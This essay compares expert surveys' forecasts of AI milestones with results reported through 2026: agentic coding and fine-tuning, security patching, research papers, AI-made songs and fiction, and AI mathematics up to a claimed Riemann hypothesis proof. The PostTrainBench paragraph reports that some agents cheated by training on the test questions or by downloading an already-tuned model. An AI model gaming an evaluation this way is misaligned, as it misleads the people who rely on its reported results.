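The website task requires the pages a customer sees, the server behind them and secure payments. In September 2024 the software company Replit released an agent that could build and publish a working web application from a description, and several competitors soon offered the same. This is the core ability the task requires, but security is weaker. Veracode, a software security company, tested more than 100 models in 2025 and found known types of security flaw in 45% of the code samples the models wrote. Current agents could almost certainly build an acceptable site. The milestone has no date under a strict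 reading only because nobody seems to have published a test of the whole task, including an independent check of the payment system.

The fine-tuning milestone requires an agent to download an open model and train it further to raise its score on a chosen benchmark. In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published seven research engineering tasks, including tuning a small language model to answer questions. Across all seven, the best agents outscored human experts when both had two hours, but with more time the experts outscored the agents.

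PostTrainBench, a test from March 2026, matches the survey's wording more closely. It gave agents ten hours and one processor to improve small open models. The best agent raised the models' average score to about 23%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' own developers had tuned. This meets the milestone, which requires only an improvement. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model someone else had already tuned, so any single success needs careful checking.

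In November 2024, at about the same time as METR's test, Google reported that its Big Sleep agent had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most of the world's phones. SQLite's developers wrote the fix, so AI did only half of the task.

The other half came in August 2025, at the final of a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Seven teams built systems that searched large open-source projects with no human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. The teams had worked extensively on these systems beforehand, but the milestone limits only what people tell a system about the task at hand. On a strict reading, the milestone was therefore met in August 2025, less than two years after respondents had ranked the task 33rd of 39.

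They may have ranked it so low because finding such flaws is a rare and well-paid skill among people. But a computer can often confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch removes it, and an agent can read millions of lines of code, which people would find tedious. These advantages matter less for the many research tasks where success is hard to check.

### Replicating papers and writing new ones

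Two kinds of test measure whether agents can replicate research, and their results differ greatly. In CORE-Bench, from Princeton University, the agent receives a paper's original code and must get it running and report the results. When the benchmark appeared in September 2024, the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95% after the organisers had corrected grading errors, and they declared the benchmark solved.

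OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 recent conference papers from the text alone, without the original code. The papers' authors helped break them down into 8,316 small requirements, of which the best agent met 21%. On a subset of three papers, doctoral students in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours of work, while the best model tested on the same papers reached 27%.

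The survey's milestone falls between these two tests. It refers to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, whose participants may use a paper's original code but should examine whether its main claims hold up. CORE-Bench therefore gives an approximate date of December 2025. There seems to be no public case of an agent completing a full replication to the challenge's standards by itself, though agents have improved a great deal since PaperBench appeared.

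Writing a new paper came first if the milestone is dated loosely, although it sounds harder and respondents expected it later. In March 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that a paper by its AI Scientist system had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The system had chosen the hypothesis, run the experiments and written the text. The reviewers' scores averaged 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed in advance.

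The achievement was modest. Only one of the three papers Sakana submitted passed. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. The system also made citation errors, in one case crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher.

Two months later the start-up Intology announced that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. That is a much higher standard, but the milestone requires a leading machine learning conference and no human help. This conference is about language technology, not machine learning in general, and people had prepared the figures and corrected some of the formatting. The paper therefore narrowly misses the milestone, which still has no strict date.

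Writing probably came before replicating partly because an agent writing a new paper can choose a question that suits the available time and computing power and drop an idea that fails. An agent replicating a paper has to make someone else's experiment work. Peer reviewers also judge a paper mostly by its text, while PaperBench ran the agent's code.

Apart from this pair, the loose dates match the order respondents gave for the five tasks, if the two November 2024 results count as a tie. Respondents placed the harder research tasks too far behind the physical ones. They expected AI to patch a security flaw or replicate a paper only after a robot could assemble any LEGO set, which no robot is close to doing.

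### The tasks OpenAI's agents finish unaided

Benchmarks use tasks selected and cleaned up in advance, but OpenAI has published figures for the work its own researchers hand to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results, which count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
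|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates depended heavily on the kind of work, even among tasks that the same researchers ordinarily do. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI acknowledged that the figures don't isolate improvements in the models, because researchers may have changed what they delegated. This could raise the success rate as researchers learn which tasks suit agents, or lower it as they come to trust agents with harder ones. Outside the company, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual users giving OpenAI's coding tool at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

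OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The company sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents were doing more in every phase, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output.

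The researchers value the agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. Yet in interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

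### The occupation of AI researcher

The surveys asked about four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. In 2016, the median predictions for AI researcher were far later than those for the other three. Grace and colleagues reported these medians by the region where respondents had studied as undergraduates.

| Median years after 2016 | Europe | North America | Asia |
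|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

The forecasts in the Asian column are inconsistent, because machines can't take over every occupation in 104 years if they need 109 to take over AI research. The 2023 results have a similar problem, because respondents still expected machines to take over AI research last of the four named occupations, and after 2047, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

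Survey respondents consistently predict later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Grace and colleagues report medians of 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations in 2022, and 2047 and 2116 in 2023. They don't know why the dates differ so much. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, including a request to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first of a job that is hard to automate may well have led respondents to give later dates.

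Many respondents thought of work like their own. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common category of answers to that request in 2023, with 91, ahead of the natural and social sciences with 77. People know the awkward details of their own work but may not see those of a truck driver's work, which would make their own job look unusually hard to automate. Respondents could also have had a sound argument, since AI researchers would be needed until every other job had been automated. The evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

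Some gap between tasks and jobs is reasonable, though, at least when AI can do many tasks and not all of them. Suppose agents can do a share *p* of a researcher's work at *s* times human speed, and a person has to do the rest. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do half the work ten times as fast, the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much. Even doing that half infinitely fast would only double the output. If agents do 90% of the work ten times as fast, the researcher gets through about 5.3 times as much, and the remaining 10% takes up more than half of their time. In its September report, OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

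Errors also build up over a long project. If an agent had a 46% chance of finishing each of ten consecutive tasks and nobody corrected its failures, it would complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. At 95% per task, it would still fail to complete all ten in about 40% of attempts. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty because real agents can detect some failures and try again. But when a person has to catch the failures, the agent is useful long before it can replace that person, and checking its work becomes a larger part of the person's job.

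Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026, Claude was working at that level on about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Claude also did the rating, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the trend.

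Research overall has sped up by less than such a jump might suggest. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. The study had no control group, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

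No lab has automated the occupation of AI researcher, so the 2016 forecasts have not yet been proven wrong, but they look far too late. They put the automation of AI research 67 to 113 years after that of truck driving, depending on the region, but agents now do much of the daily work of AI research while driverless trucks run on a limited set of routes. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about seven decades before even the European median, but it describes a system that works under human supervision. If that supervision remains necessary, the system would not meet the survey's condition of "unaided machines".

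## Songs and novels

Only an audience can judge a song or a story, unlike a program, which a computer can test. So the 2016 survey tied its three creative milestones to standards the public already recognised: a famous artist's own work, the US Top 40 and the *New York Times* best-seller list. The table gives the dates as of December 2026.

| Milestone | Median after 2016 | Loose date | Strict date |
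|---|---|---|---|
| Song indistinguishable from a particular artist's new work | 10.8 years (2027) | June 2024 | Not yet reached |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 years (2027) | August 2026 | Not yet reached |
| Novel or short story good enough for the best-seller list | 33 years (2049) | August 2025 | Not yet reached |

### How the forecast for the novel moved

The forecast for the book soon moved much earlier. The 2019 respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2034, whereas the 2016 answers gave 2059 when Zhang and colleagues combined them in the same way. The 2022 forecast was 2032, according to Alexander, who used only the fixed-probabilities answers. The 2016 forecast based on the same type of answers was 2046. Over the same period, the forecast for the Top 40 song moved from 2026 to 2029, so the gap between the two shrank from 20 years to three.

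The shift in 2019 is more striking because two changes had made the question harder, which should have pushed the forecast later. In 2016, a lab only had to be able to produce a novel or short story "good enough" for the list. The 2019 question was about a novel that "reaches" the list, and the result had to be achieved and made public.

But only 17 of the 2019 respondents gave fixed-probabilities forecasts for the novel. Their median was 15 years, and one said 1,000. When Zhang and colleagues tested the milestones one at a time, the change for the novel was not statistically significant. A mostly new group also gave an early date in 2022, which makes a fluke less likely.

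Zhang and colleagues suggest that the change may reflect progress in language models based on the transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017. The timing fits, because OpenAI had shown in February 2019 that GPT-2 could write several fairly coherent paragraphs of a story. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the forecast for the Putnam mathematics competition moved even further, by 29 years, when language models could barely do arithmetic. Respondents may also have become less willing to give very distant dates for anything.

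### Can listeners tell?

Generating a song is harder than generating text partly because audio contains so much data. Four minutes at CD quality is about 10.6 million numbers per channel (44,100 a second for 240 seconds), far too many for a model to predict one at a time. OpenAI's Jukebox, from April 2020, first compressed the audio by a factor of 128, to about 83,000 codes. One model predicted these codes in sequence, guided by lyrics, a genre and an artist's name, and two more models filled in the detail. Jukebox took about nine hours to produce a minute of music. Its songs were noisy and had no repeating choruses.

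By spring 2024 the American start-ups Suno and Udio offered generators that turned a short description into a complete song, with clear vocals and a chorus, in a minute or two. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer published a survey in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks and had to say which ones were wholly AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% failed. That sounds more decisive than it is, because someone who guesses on each of three tracks will make at least one mistake 87.5% of the time:

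1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875

A Brazilian team led by Flavio Figueiredo ran a more careful test the same year. Listeners heard pairs of songs, one by a person and one that a user had made with Suno, and had to identify the AI-generated song. When the team paired songs at random, listeners did little better than chance. When the two songs were similar in style, they were right about two-thirds of the time, often because of something in the voice or the sound quality.

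These tests show that AI songs can pass for human work in casual listening. The survey's milestone is harder, because experienced listeners must be unable to tell an AI song from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. Her fans know her voice and habits well, and are effectively comparing similar songs, the condition in which Figueiredo's listeners did best. A proper test would also need her unreleased recordings, since fans would recognise the rest. Nobody seems to have run one, so the milestone has no strict date.

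The better loose date is June 2024, almost three years before the median forecast, because AI was by then generating whole songs. That month, the major record companies sued Suno and Udio for training on their recordings without permission. They alleged that the generators could produce vocals indistinguishable from those of stars including Bruce Springsteen and ABBA. The companies had an interest in making this claim, and their examples resembled old songs rather than new ones. The date could be April 2023 if AI only has to make part of the song. An anonymous musician then released "Heart on My Sleeve", which seemed to feature Drake and The Weeknd and drew millions of plays before streaming services removed it. A person had written and sung the song, and AI had changed the voice.

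The lawsuits also give the companies a reason to hide this ability. Suno and Udio block prompts that name an artist, so the public versions may be worse at imitation than the underlying models.

### "Rubberz" and the charts

The US Top 40 usually means the first 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio play and sales across all genres. Billboard also publishes many smaller charts, where a high place means much less. "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song credited to a virtual singer called Breaking Rust, topped the Country Digital Song Sales chart in 2025. That chart counts only paid downloads of country songs, and a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on it, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

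| Song | Chart | Highest place reported | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk" (2025) | US Country Digital Song Sales | 1 | The song |
| Version of "Like a Prayer" (2026) | Australian singles by ARIA, the industry body | 2 | Vocals and drums |
| "Rubberz" (2026) | US Hot 100 | 58 | Most of the song, by the best evidence |
| Korean ballad (2026) | Melon, South Korea | 1 | The song |

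The first AI-generated song on the Hot 100 was "Rubberz", a 1980s-style pop song that the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released in June 2026. It had risen to number 58 by early August, according to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026).

For months Fenix Flexin denied that AI had made the song. Medasin, a hip-hop producer, then showed that he could easily recreate its vocal style with a generator called Treblo, and that the file name of an early snippet included Treblo's former name. Treblo released a tool for detecting its own output, which classified the song as "very likely Treblo". The company says the tool's false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, but it also benefits from being linked to a hit. *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With* (Catlin, 2026) reports that Fenix Flexin eventually admitted he had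 used AI, though he said he had not used it in the recording.

Medasin says Fenix Flexin took a finished song from Treblo, used software to separate it into vocals, instruments, bass and drums, and added his own voice underneath. If so, listeners heard slightly more than the machine's output. The milestone requires the system to "output the complete song as an audio file", so people could have disputed whether "Rubberz" met it even if the song had reached the Top 40.

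No AI-generated song appears to have done that, so the strict date remains open. The loose date is August 2026 because a place on the main US chart is the closest result to the one the survey describes. If charts in other countries count, the loose date is August 2024, when "Verknallt in einen Talahon", a comic song with lyrics by a person and music and singing by Udio, reached number 48 in Germany. By November 2026 an AI-generated ballad had spent three days at number one on Melon, a major South Korean chart, according to The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026).

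### Quality and popularity

The 2016 survey's milestone required only a song "good enough to reach" the Top 40, and many songs of that standard never reach it. Deezer estimates that 44% of the tracks uploaded to its service in 2026 are AI-generated, according to Stereogum. Almost none of these tracks become hits, but most songs by people don't either, so their failure is weak evidence of what the best generators can do.

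A place on the chart is not pure evidence of quality either. Fenix Flexin already had an audience as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, and his publicist, Audible Treats (2026), lists endorsements from Justin Bieber and Tyler, the Creator. An unknown person uploading the same file might have found few listeners. But the publicist also says that "Rubberz" topped the global chart of Shazam, an app that identifies music, which suggests many listeners liked the sound before they knew whose song it was.

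Knowing that a machine made a song can change what people think of it. Before the admission, HotNewHipHop (2026) called "Rubberz" "one of the year's most welcome surprises". Once the evidence had mounted, Stereogum called it "genuinely terrible". The two critics have different tastes, so the contrast proves little, but an experiment with fiction found a similar effect. The economist Martin Abel and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short story and showed it to more than 650 people, telling half that AI had written it and half that a human had. Those told it was AI's work rated it as more predictable and less authentic, but they were willing to give up just as much money and time to read the ending.

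Chart rules may soon make popularity an even worse measure of quality. ARIA has excluded wholly AI-generated tracks since the end of August 2026 and requires that people write the song and perform the lead vocal and main instruments, according to Rock 102's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). The major record companies want charts everywhere to accept only songs that are largely human-made and use licensed AI tools. As of August, Billboard allowed AI-generated songs and planned to label them. If Billboard adopts the companies' rule, a machine could compose the most popular song in America and still not meet the 2019 survey's wording, which requires the song to reach the Top 40.

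### Fiction in blind tests

The best evidence on the quality of machine-written fiction comes from short texts. In October 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon published an experiment in which AI models competed with graduates and students of leading American writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. 159 readers, including 28 with the same kind of training as the human writers, compared the passages without knowing which were written by AI.

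When the researchers gave ordinary models detailed instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, trained readers preferred the machine's passages, both for their quality and for their likeness to the author. A detector flagged 97% of the ordinary models' passages as AI, but only 3% of those written after the extra training. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author.

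In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test with complete stories, posting eight of about 350 words each on his blog. GPT-5 had written four, and Lawrence and three other published novelists, including the best-selling Robin Hobb, had written the rest. Nearly a thousand people voted. They could not reliably tell which stories GPT-5 had written, and on average they rated those slightly higher. The voters were self-selected, and the novelists did not become successful by writing very short stories.

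August 2025 is therefore a generous loose date for the book milestone. It relies on the 2016 wording, under which a short story qualifies if it is good enough for the *New York Times* list, whether or not it appears there. But the list ranks books, and a novel needs a plot and characters that stay consistent for perhaps 90,000 words, about 250 times the length of Lawrence's stories. A model that writes attractive pages could still make mistakes later in the book about what each character knows. Nobody seems to have published a blind comparison of whole novels, which would take each reader many hours. If the milestone requires a book-length work, it has no date even on a loose reading.

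No book known to be largely machine-written has reached the list either. One could have done so secretly, just as "Rubberz" was on the radio for weeks while its performer denied using AI. Reaching the list usually takes several thousand sales in a week, which depends heavily on the publisher and the author's name, so a book can be good enough and still miss it. In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a detective novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, as Robert Galbraith. It got good reviews but sold only about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in its first three months. When a newspaper revealed who had written it, it became a best-seller within days.

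By the loose dates, the imitation of a famous artist came first, then the story, then the Top 40 song. So the respondents got the order of one of the three pairs wrong, or none if the German chart counts. They made a larger error about the gap between the song and the book. They expected the book more than 21 years after the Top 40 song, but a machine's short stories were competitive with those of professional novelists a year before an AI-generated song entered the Hot 100.

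## Mathematics, from the Putnam competition to open problems

The 2016 respondents expected only mathematics to take AI longer than writing a best-seller. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition in 2050 and to routinely prove publishable theorems in 2059. AI reached the Putnam standard in late 2025. A year later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

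The table gives the dates as of December 2026 and includes a task about famous open problems that the 2023 survey added.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Place among 39 tasks in 2023 | Loose date | Strict date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 33.8 years after 2016 (2050) | 30th | November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 43.4 years after 2016 (2059) | 38th | September 2026 | Not yet reached |
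| Solve a long-standing open problem | After 2047 (2023 survey) | 39th | September 2026 | Not yet reached |

### Forecasts that moved by decades

The two mathematics forecasts changed more than any others on the 2016 list. According to Alexander, who uses the fixed-probabilities medians, between the 2016 and 2022 surveys the Putnam forecast moved from 2051 to 2027 and the forecast for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037.

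Progress in machine mathematics explains little of this. When researchers published MATH, a test of competition problems, in 2021, the best language model solved about 7% of it. Google's Minerva raised the score to 50%, but Google announced it at the end of June 2022, more than two weeks after that year's survey had opened. Before either result, the 2019 respondents had given a much earlier date for the Putnam than the 2016 respondents.

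The new Putnam date was also the same as the 2022 dates for folding laundry, assembling LEGO and telephone banking. All of them were five years away, which may simply be what people say about a task that sounds hard but possible. The 2016 medians were unreliable too, because only about half of the 45 people asked about the Putnam, and about half of the 31 asked about theorems, were given this framing. The 2022 respondents came much closer to the right date for the Putnam, but they may not have had a good reason for their answer.

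In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". Their main example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Respondents expected this last of all 39 tasks, and later than high-level machine intelligence, which they expected by 2047. That looks contradictory, because machines that do every task better than people must also be better at mathematical research.

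Strictly, the two forecasts can both be right. High-level machine intelligence only has to outperform human workers, and no mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis in more than 160 years, so a machine could be slightly better than every mathematician and still fail. But it would have to solve only one problem from the list, and people occasionally solve such problems, as Grigori Perelman did with the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. Machines that were better and cheaper than human mathematicians would probably solve one before long.

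More likely, respondents never compared the two dates. Most of the people who estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive never saw the question about open problems. The phrase "every task" is also vague, whereas the Riemann hypothesis brings to mind generations of failed attempts. Respondents made a similar mistake about surgeons, expecting machines to replace them only after machines could do every task.

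### How a computer checks a proof

The first strong results came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems. People also had to translate the problems into a formal mathematical language before AlphaProof could work on them.

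They translated them into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean consists of steps that a computer can verify one by one. Suppose someone wants to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. If *a* is twice some number *k*, and *b* is twice some number *m*, then *a* + *b* should be twice (*k* + *m*). In Lean this is

```
example (a b k m : ℕ) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
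    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the assumptions, which have the names `ha` and `hb`, and the claim. The last line is the proof, and it tells Lean to rewrite the claim three times:

- Using `ha`, the claim becomes 2*k* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*).
- Using `hb`, it becomes 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).
- Using `Nat.mul_add`, the rule for multiplying out brackets, it becomes 2*k* + 2*m* = 2*k* + 2*m*.

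Both sides are now the same, so Lean accepts the proof. If the author had claimed that the sum was 2(*k* + *m* + 1), the two sides would have differed by 2 and Lean would have rejected the proof, however persuasive the accompanying explanation. Lean also reports what remains to be proved, so an AI system can try something else.

A reader of a Lean proof doesn't have to trust the person or model that wrote it, because every proof must pass through the kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The reader has to trust the kernel and make sure that the theorem's statement means what it should. A person still has to check the statement, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong one.

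### Learning from answers that can be checked

AlphaProof learned from this checking by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof searched for the proofs itself, so people did not have to write them, and training made the steps in successful proofs more likely. As the system improved, it could prove harder statements and learn from those proofs too.

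Most language models learned to reason in ordinary language, with a simpler kind of check. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one such method in January 2025 with its R1 model. The model writes several attempts at a problem that has a known answer, and a program gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score

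A = (r − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes every piece of text in the right attempts somewhat more likely and every piece in the wrong ones somewhat less likely. When all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that are hard for the current model but that it can sometimes solve.

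This training doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reason. It raised the score of an early version of R1 on AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers, from 16% to 71%. The model's attempts also grew from hundreds of words to thousands, because attempts in which it checked its work or abandoned a bad approach were more often correct.

But a model can reach the right final answer by luck, and a proof has no final answer to check. Lean checks formal proofs. For proofs in ordinary language, developers can train a second model to find gaps, as DeepSeek did later in 2025, though that model can also make mistakes.

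In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems in English and within the contest's time limit. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Forecasters had generally considered a gold-medal score unlikely so soon. Neither model solved the last problem, but five students earned perfect scores.

Since then developers have combined the two methods by having general models write Lean and respond to its error messages. Google's LEAP raised a general model's success rate on a set of olympiad problems in Lean from under 10% to 70%, according to traeai's *什么是 Putnam 2025*, a Chinese news summary. A specialised system of gold-medal standard scored 48%.

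### The Putnam

The Putnam has twelve problems worth ten points each, which students work on in two three-hour sessions. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its new model, DeepSeekMath-V2, had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the top student scored 90. This result sets the loose date but not the strict one, because the problems had been public for almost a year and solutions could have been in the training data.

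The next exam, on 6 December 2025, removed that doubt. The start-up Axiom received each set of problems from an official proctor after the session began, according to its *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Its system, AxiomProver, solved eight problems in Lean before the exam ended and the other four over the following days. The best student scored 110, according to *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* from the MAA, which runs the contest.

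AxiomProver's eight complete solutions within the time limit were worth at most 80 points, so it did not match the best students under competition conditions, though it beat them with extra time. The survey's wording specifies the difficulty of the questions but no time limit, so the strict date is December 2025, about 24 years before the median forecast. Requiring a system to keep to the Putnam's hours would make the date later, but probably only by months. Other systems soon did about as well. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) lists a second system that solved all twelve problems. *MechMath* (2026) describes one that solved eleven, and a cheaper version that solved nine at an average of less than $10 and 70 minutes per problem.

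Writing proofs in Lean made the exam harder in some ways. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, AxiomProver spent 185 minutes on problem A2, five minutes more than students had for the whole morning session, and its proof was 556 lines long. Axiom classes A2 as easy for people but laborious for the system, because a person can see at a glance that some expression is positive, while a formal proof has to establish it.

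The improvement in formal proof was very fast. PutnamBench is a collection of 672 problems from past exams, written in Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces its rankings from January 2026:

| System | Problems solved | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | One attempt each |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | One attempt each |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts each |
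| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | Ten processor-days each |
| Aleph Prover, up to $100 a problem | 500 | $23 on average |
| Aleph Prover, up to $1,400 a problem | 668 | $68 on average |

R1 had been released only a year earlier. The table exaggerates how much mathematical ability grew, since R1 had one attempt and had not learned to write Lean well, and solutions to the old exams are easy to find in English. Still, the last two rows show that by then a developer could get most of the remaining solutions by using more computing time.

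### Open problems

A Putnam problem has a known solution of a page or two, while nobody knows how long a proof of an open problem would be or whether the statement is true. The first open problems that AI solved with little help were obscure. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a Lean system from the company Harmonic solved one of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Around the same time, AxiomProver settled four research questions, including a conjecture by Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron.

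By August the results were more significant. In one case, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and Claude produced a Lean version with another employee.

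On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had described progress he had made on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. A dispute over credit followed. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, notes that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean.

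On a loose reading, both research milestones were reached when the Navier–Stokes problem was solved. The problem was long-standing, its solution would be publishable in any mathematics journal, and AI did a large part of the work. The dates on a strict reading depend on how much the people involved contributed.

On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture is about number systems in which a number can have more than one factorisation. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians use class groups to measure how badly unique factorisation fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. A team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

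### The Riemann hypothesis

Between these two results, on 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day, which would have been huge news by itself.

The hypothesis concerns the function

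ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians can extend to complex values of *s* where the sum itself has no finite value. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part exactly ½. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a smooth estimate of it (the integral of 1/ln t up to x), then the hypothesis implies that

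|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The formula allows an error of about 1.1 million. People had checked many such cases, but only a proof could rule out a violation at some enormous x.

The new proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised around 1969 for a related, easier problem, which amounts to counting the solutions of certain equations. The method uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a zero repeated ten times as ten. If every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. More repetitions at the same degree would give a lower limit.

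Repeated vanishing is defined using derivatives, and there is no natural way to differentiate a whole number, so the method doesn't obviously carry over to whole numbers. In the statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge explains that he and Claude imitated repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one more vanishing. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

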